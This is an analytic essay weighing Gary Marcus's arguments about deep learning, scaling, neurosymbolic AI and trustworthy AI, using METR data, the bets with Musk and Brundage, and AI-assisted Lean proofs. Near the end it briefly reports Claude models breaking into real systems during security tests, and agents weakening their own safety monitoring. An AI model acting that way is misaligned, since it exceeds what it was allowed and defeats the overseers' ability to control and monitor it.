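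In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They admitted that Douglas Hofstadter had been right to warn Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks. They also had some evidence beyond their own impressions, since systems that picked the right answer apparently could not pick the right explanation for it.

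The paper is unusually candid, but it creates a problem for the argument from mistakes. Marcus and Davis count a model's wrong answer about the frogs as evidence that it lacks common sense, but when a model passes a test that Davis helped design to require common sense, they conclude that the test was bad. That conclusion is sometimes right, particularly if somebody can show how the model passed without common sense. But if they always draw it, no performance could count against their theory.

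Marcus now cites different kinds of failure. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) listed "not make stuff up" first among the things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) complained that the systems are still poor at following instructions. Both complaints are about how often models go wrong, and they fit his original demand for AI that people can count on. They are weaker evidence for his diagnosis that the systems lack a model of the world, because a system can make things up for many other reasons.

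### The wall

Marcus's most quoted prediction is the title of an essay he published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was more cautious in the text, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that diminishing returns might be close. He argued that the "scaling laws" OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020 described how well a network predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. They were also only observed trends, he argued, and might stop. He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

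In June, Marcus wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that there was a 90% chance that AI needed a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it needed to include symbol manipulation. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus gave a less than 20% chance that scaling existing network designs alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as flexible as a person) and error-free reasoning. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that was "just bigger" than GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about them.

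Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise all the essay's concerns again. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as being about why scaling would not get to AGI. That is a fair account of much of the argument, but the claim of diminishing returns is about the pace of improvement, which other people have measured.

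METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on a largely software-based set of tasks. The best public models had reached about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original estimate for 2019 to 2025 as a doubling every seven months. Growth has therefore sped up from about threefold a year to about tenfold, rather than showing diminishing returns.

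In a second study, METR judged that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this judgement properly.

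The time-horizon figures also need care. A model that fails half of its 27-hour tasks is impressive, but not robust in Marcus's sense. The long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Models do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the current data show anything like a wall, it is on these hard-to-score tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on such tasks too.

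GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly through a larger training run on text. Since then developers have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let models reason at length before answering, and connected them to tools such as programs that run code. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, gave the same explanation for the faster pace and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. By November it had not slowed. METR tests whole systems, so its curve doesn't show how much training, longer reasoning and tools each contributed.

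In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 noticeably better at some standard tests. On his first attempt, Davis found a question on which the method failed. He asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months. This failure was a poor guide to how much the method would improve once developers trained models to use it.

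Whether Marcus was right about scaling therefore depends on what "scaling alone" means. If it means training a larger GPT-3 on more text, developers no longer rely on it, which gives him some support but also means that nobody has built the GPT-10 that would oblige him to make his video. If it means relying on computation in general, as Sutton does, then reinforcement learning is more of the same, and Marcus's warning about diminishing returns was wrong. Neither reading gives much support to the case for symbols, since reinforcement learning is Sutton's own field. The use of tools gives it more, because Marcus said in 2022 that he would count it as a paradigm shift if an LLM became one component of a larger system with a readable and writable symbolic memory.

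### Bets with deadlines

In the spring of 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He and Davis chose five tasks, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that other people had raised the stake to $500,000 within days. Musk never replied, so no bet was made.

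Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet from Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. The bet excludes physical tasks. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed. The judges are to consider what is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task.

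The bet is still open, so the last column of the table is an estimate from public evidence. The column lists a task as "disputed" if reasonable judges could disagree about it.

| Task | Musk challenge (3 of 5, due 2029) | Brundage bet (8 of 10, due end of 2027) | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain the characters and plot, invent nothing | Yes | Yes, and know when to laugh | Disputed: "invent nothing" is a strict standard |
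| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text | Yes | Yes | Probably met |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes, 20 papers out of 20 | Probably met, though a perfect score is demanding |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Disputed: the length is no obstacle, "reliably" and "bug-free" are |
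| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Unmet |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | No | Yes | Disputed: "almost any" is hard to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, nearly unaided | No | Yes | Unmet |
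| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays nearly unaided | No | Yes | Unmet |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries nearly unaided | No | Yes | Disputed |

On this count, AI has more or less completed two of the tasks, and six are in dispute. Brundage needs all six to win the bet unless AI writes a prize-worthy book or screenplay in the next year. Even if AI completes every other task on the list, he needs at least one of the last three, which are the book, the screenplay and the scientific discovery. The discovery looks the most likely, and the bet could depend on whether the judges accept a major mathematical result as a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre.

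The Musk challenge looks worse for Marcus. If AI completes one more task, either the film or the code, he will probably lose years before the deadline. Forecasters expected this difference early on. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But on a related question there, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements he had proposed would happen before 2030.

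Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast that no single system would solve "more than 4" of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but couldn't pass any four of the tasks. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor checked had overestimated progress, including Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Taylor notes a selection effect, since people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars against it, and again got no reply.

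Marcus has also warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In November 2026 he wrote that falling AI share prices looked like a bubble popping, but admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

### The forecaster and the theory

Marcus has been good at predicting what AI companies and their admirers would fail to deliver on time, but bad at predicting which mistakes would last and how fast models would improve. His successes are weak evidence for neurosymbolic AI, because someone with no opinion about symbols would have made much the same short-term forecasts just by assuming that Musk's dates were too early.

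The February 2020 claim came closest to testing the theory, and LLMs no longer resemble GPT-2. There are at least three possible explanations. The networks may have learned usable models of the world during training, in which case Marcus was right about what AI needs and wrong to doubt that scaling would supply it. Good performance on these tasks may require much less of a world model than he thought, which would count against his central claim. Or the symbolic tools around the networks may account for much of the performance, which is close to what he proposed. A list of right and wrong answers can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to look inside the networks, as Marcus's mapping test requires, or remove the tools and see what the models can still do.

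## Whether symbolic parts make AI more capable and more trustworthy

Marcus thinks the best recent AI systems prove him right. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could write and run Python code. An LLM that passes a calculation to Python is using variables, bindings and operations, even if the network itself has none. He went further in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he called it a "massive vindication".

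### Claude Code and the meaning of "neurosymbolic"

Claude Code consists of an LLM and a harness, the ordinary program that gives the LLM tools, runs its commands and decides what happens next. Marcus picked out a 3,167-line stretch of the harness, much of it a single if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. In his view, Anthropic wrote this code because LLMs are too erratic to trust with patterns that have to be right, and Claude Code owes its success to this symbolic part rather than to scaling.

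But nearly all software contains if-then statements. A reader replied under the essay that GPT-3's developers had already used simple string matching to flag unacceptable text. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic when it wrote that a person died after drinking cranberry and grape juice, and Marcus was wrong to treat its mistakes as those of a pure neural network. A chatbot with a login page would also qualify, because a program checks the password by exact rules.

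A stricter test is whether the symbolic part works out any of the answer. AlphaGo passes because its tree search changes which move it plays. A Python interpreter passes when it does the arithmetic, but code that formats the output or retries a failed connection doesn't. By this test, Claude Code is neurosymbolic mainly because it can run programs and use the results, rather than because of its 486 branches.

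Claude Code is also far from what Marcus proposed in 2020. He says only that the first of his four steps, a hybrid architecture, has "already come to pass", which is fair if "hybrid" is defined loosely. The second step was a large store of abstract, causal knowledge. Claude Code's harness has rules about commands and permissions, but any knowledge the system has about bottles or time is in the network's weights. The third step was reasoning. Compilers and tests do some of this, but the LLM does most of it in ordinary words, with no guarantee that one sentence follows from the last. For the fourth step, cognitive models, the agent can keep a to-do list and notes in files. These are close to the readable and writable symbolic memory that Marcus asked for in 2022, but the LLM writes the notes, and nothing ensures that they are true.

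### What the tools add

The cleanest test of whether symbolic parts help is to run the same network with and without them. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 solved 88.9% of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard American school mathematics contest, on its own and 98.4% with Python. Python removed most of the errors, but the network already solved most of the problems without it. xAI reported a larger gain for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, from about 25% to 39%. But Grok 4's tools included web search, so some of that gain may have come from looking up answers rather than from symbolic reasoning.

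The choice of harness seems to matter less. In February 2026 METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, gave models a significantly longer time horizon than METR's own simpler harnesses. Those harnesses also let a model run commands, so the result doesn't show that tools are useless. But the result makes it hard to attribute Claude Code's success to the elaborate conditional that Marcus admired.

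*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes the opposite experiment, a program called AlexNot that has no neural network. AlexNot attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids illustrating a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance. AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, guided by hand-built detectors for basic concepts that all people share, such as movement and counting. These detectors are much closer to Marcus's innate frameworks than anything in Claude Code.

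AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24%, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles NVARC can't, although the two scores may not cover the same puzzles. But Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model in February 2026, at a cost of dollars per puzzle. Case and Danger don't want AI to become purely symbolic again. They make a good argument that symbols are cheap and can improve a fairly small neural system, but their results don't show whether the strongest LLMs need them.

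### Lean and the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a better test because its symbolic tools are clearly useful. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formally written proofs. Its core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of logical rules. Mathlib, a library for Lean, contains over two million lines of definitions and theorems that hundreds of people wrote over several years. It is probably the closest anyone has come to building a successful Cyc, though only for mathematics.

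On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but no paper giving the proof in prose. The Lean and Mathlib maintainers certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

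Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were reading too much into it. He argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He also stressed how heavily the work relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no counterpart in fields like medicine, where formal proof is rarely possible. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. (Sutton uses the same match as evidence that brute force wins.)

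Alpöge's own account supports only part of this. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks, and credits the decisive idea to Claude. An older method had proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials whose zeros repeat many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these polynomials, but Claude found a way to imitate one. Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, though his guidance may still well have been essential. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the prose version was about 60,000 pages, which is still hardly elegant.

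It is unclear how much Lean helped Claude find the Riemann proof. Lean's role is clearer in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came out ten weeks earlier. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, passed ideas between the groups, and gave them the agents' own solution to a related problem. The staff did steer the work, but the mathematical ideas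 came from the agents.

The agents' work was also expensive. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the text they produced across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Computation on this scale seems to fit Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation win in the long run better than it fits Marcus's case for symbolic parts.

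Lean also played different roles in Anthropic's other results. In August Claude found a smaller result about the function in the Riemann hypothesis. According to the paper, Claude (2026), which lists the model as its author, a staff member posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic says that subagents (further instances of Claude) reviewed the proof, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. In a separate project, a team of agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. They used a harness based on Claude Code and a plan that, Anthropic says, closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof.

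| Result | What people contributed | What Lean contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta function theorem, August 2026 | Posed the problem and guided the work | A separate check |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Chose the problem and steered the agents | A check after the agents had found the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Expert guidance from Alpöge | The final check; its part in the search is unclear |
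| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | The original proof | The language of the whole project, and the check |

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the release's 377 results came from a single prompt. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that only around 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, and that three of the papers without it had already been retracted because of a sign error.

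So LLMs can find major proofs with little expert guidance and without Lean. Lean's clearest contribution is to show which proofs to believe, but developers may also have used it to grade proofs during training, and it is hard to see how Claude could have kept 17 million lines consistent without a checker.

Marcus has a stronger case when he says that mathematics is unusually easy to verify, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a very different conclusion from this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about how much valuable work has answers that a machine can test. A great deal of software work does, but work in medicine and business often doesn't.

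### From reliability to trust

In "Trust", the last chapter of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis argue that people can't trust a machine unless it is reliable, that it can't be reliable in an open-ended world unless it understands what is going on, and that understanding requires explicit models and the ability to reason over them. This argument doesn't depend on symbols making AI more capable.

Almost everyone agrees that trust requires reliability, but that reliability can come from outside the LLM. Mathematicians trust the Riemann proof even though Claude makes plenty of mistakes, because Lean would have rejected a bad step.

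Lean is also a counterexample to the idea that reliability always requires understanding. As TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains, the software only needs to confirm that each step follows from the one before, not to understand the reasoning. Marcus and Davis can reply that they mean situations where no such checker exists. A household robot with a rule against harming people needs to know what harms people and to foresee the effects of its actions. Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, so the robot needs some general understanding of people and objects. This seems right for robots, but it leaves open what form that understanding must take.

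The claim that understanding requires explicit models is the weakest part of the case, since networks can develop something like variables and bindings by themselves. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give a better reason to want explicit reasoning: people can inspect it. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of where its knowledge came from. They propose joining an LLM to Cyc, which would catch the LLM's false statements and supply chains of reasoning, while the LLM would suggest new facts and rules for Cyc. This would address the biggest gap in the 2020 programme, the step from prose to logic, but the paper doesn't test a combined system.

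The Riemann proof complicates the case for inspection. Every step is explicit, but Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from end to end. Another program can inspect its 17 million lines of logic, but a person can't in any useful sense. A Cyc-like system that reasoned about a hospital or an economy might produce explanations just as long.

A different objection is that a system can understand what people want and still not pursue it. Davis took up this issue in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a reply to the book *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it would be very hard to give a powerful AI the right goals. Davis thought a machine that intelligent could learn human ethics by reading. He suggested choosing some admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously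 disapproved of.

Davis's instruction helps explain to a machine what people want, but Bostrom was worried about motivation. An AI might predict the disapproval perfectly and carry on, because avoiding it was never its goal. The instruction works only if the machine already has the goal of following it. Marcus and Davis want AI to have human values as well as understanding, but they say much less about how to instil values than about how to represent knowledge.

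*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Marcus could fairly say that the models misunderstood their situation, but their behavior also sounds like a problem of priorities. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (2026) reported cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

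A symbolic component also failed in Anthropic's tests. The barrier between the models and the internet was ordinary software following exact rules, and it failed because somebody had misconfigured it.

### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, is the strongest example of symbols making software more trustworthy. It used to be too slow for most purposes. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. Marcus should like this hybrid, in which a neural network does the laborious writing and a symbolic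 checker rejects anything that doesn't follow.

Such a proof covers only the cases its specification describes, but it covers all of them, which no amount of testing can do. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, as long as the programs do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. It doesn't establish whether the library does what its users want or what an AI agent might do with it.

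Mathematicians have the same problem with specifications. Buzzard asks of any AI-written Lean proof whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one, so Lean hasn't checked the argument that people will read, although the theorem is proved.

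The Riemann proof did well on all four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities were able to use a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had carefully vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Breitner (2026) wrote one of these checkers. He explains in *Riemann con leche* that a spike in bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026 persuaded him to write a checker with its own proof of correctness. He hadn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

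This care was possible because the Riemann hypothesis has a short, exact statement. The rule "Do not harm anyone" has no such statement, and writing even the container axioms took Davis and his colleagues months. A checker can already enforce a rule against memory errors, but somebody must define harm in terms a program can apply before a checker can enforce a rule against it.

### Regulation and a pause

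Marcus thinks society should deal with current AI systems now rather than wait for better architectures. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. That May he told a US Senate hearing that AI needed a dedicated agency and, like new medicines, safety reviews before wide release. In 2026 he renewed his calls for regulation and a pause, and he repeated in his essay on the Riemann proof that current AI isn't trustworthy enough for many applications.

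These policies follow fairly directly from Marcus's view of reliability. If LLMs fail unpredictably, a company can't establish that one is safe by showing that it usually works, so he wants outsiders to review it before millions of people rely on it. This argument doesn't depend on his theory of symbols, since someone who thinks networks will eventually learn everything they need could support the same rules because of the 2026 incidents.

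People who expect scaling to produce enormously capable AI have to weigh its dangers against the benefits that a pause would delay. Marcus thinks that robust AI requires a different approach anyway, so he would expect to lose much less by pausing the training of ever larger LLMs while researchers work on that approach.
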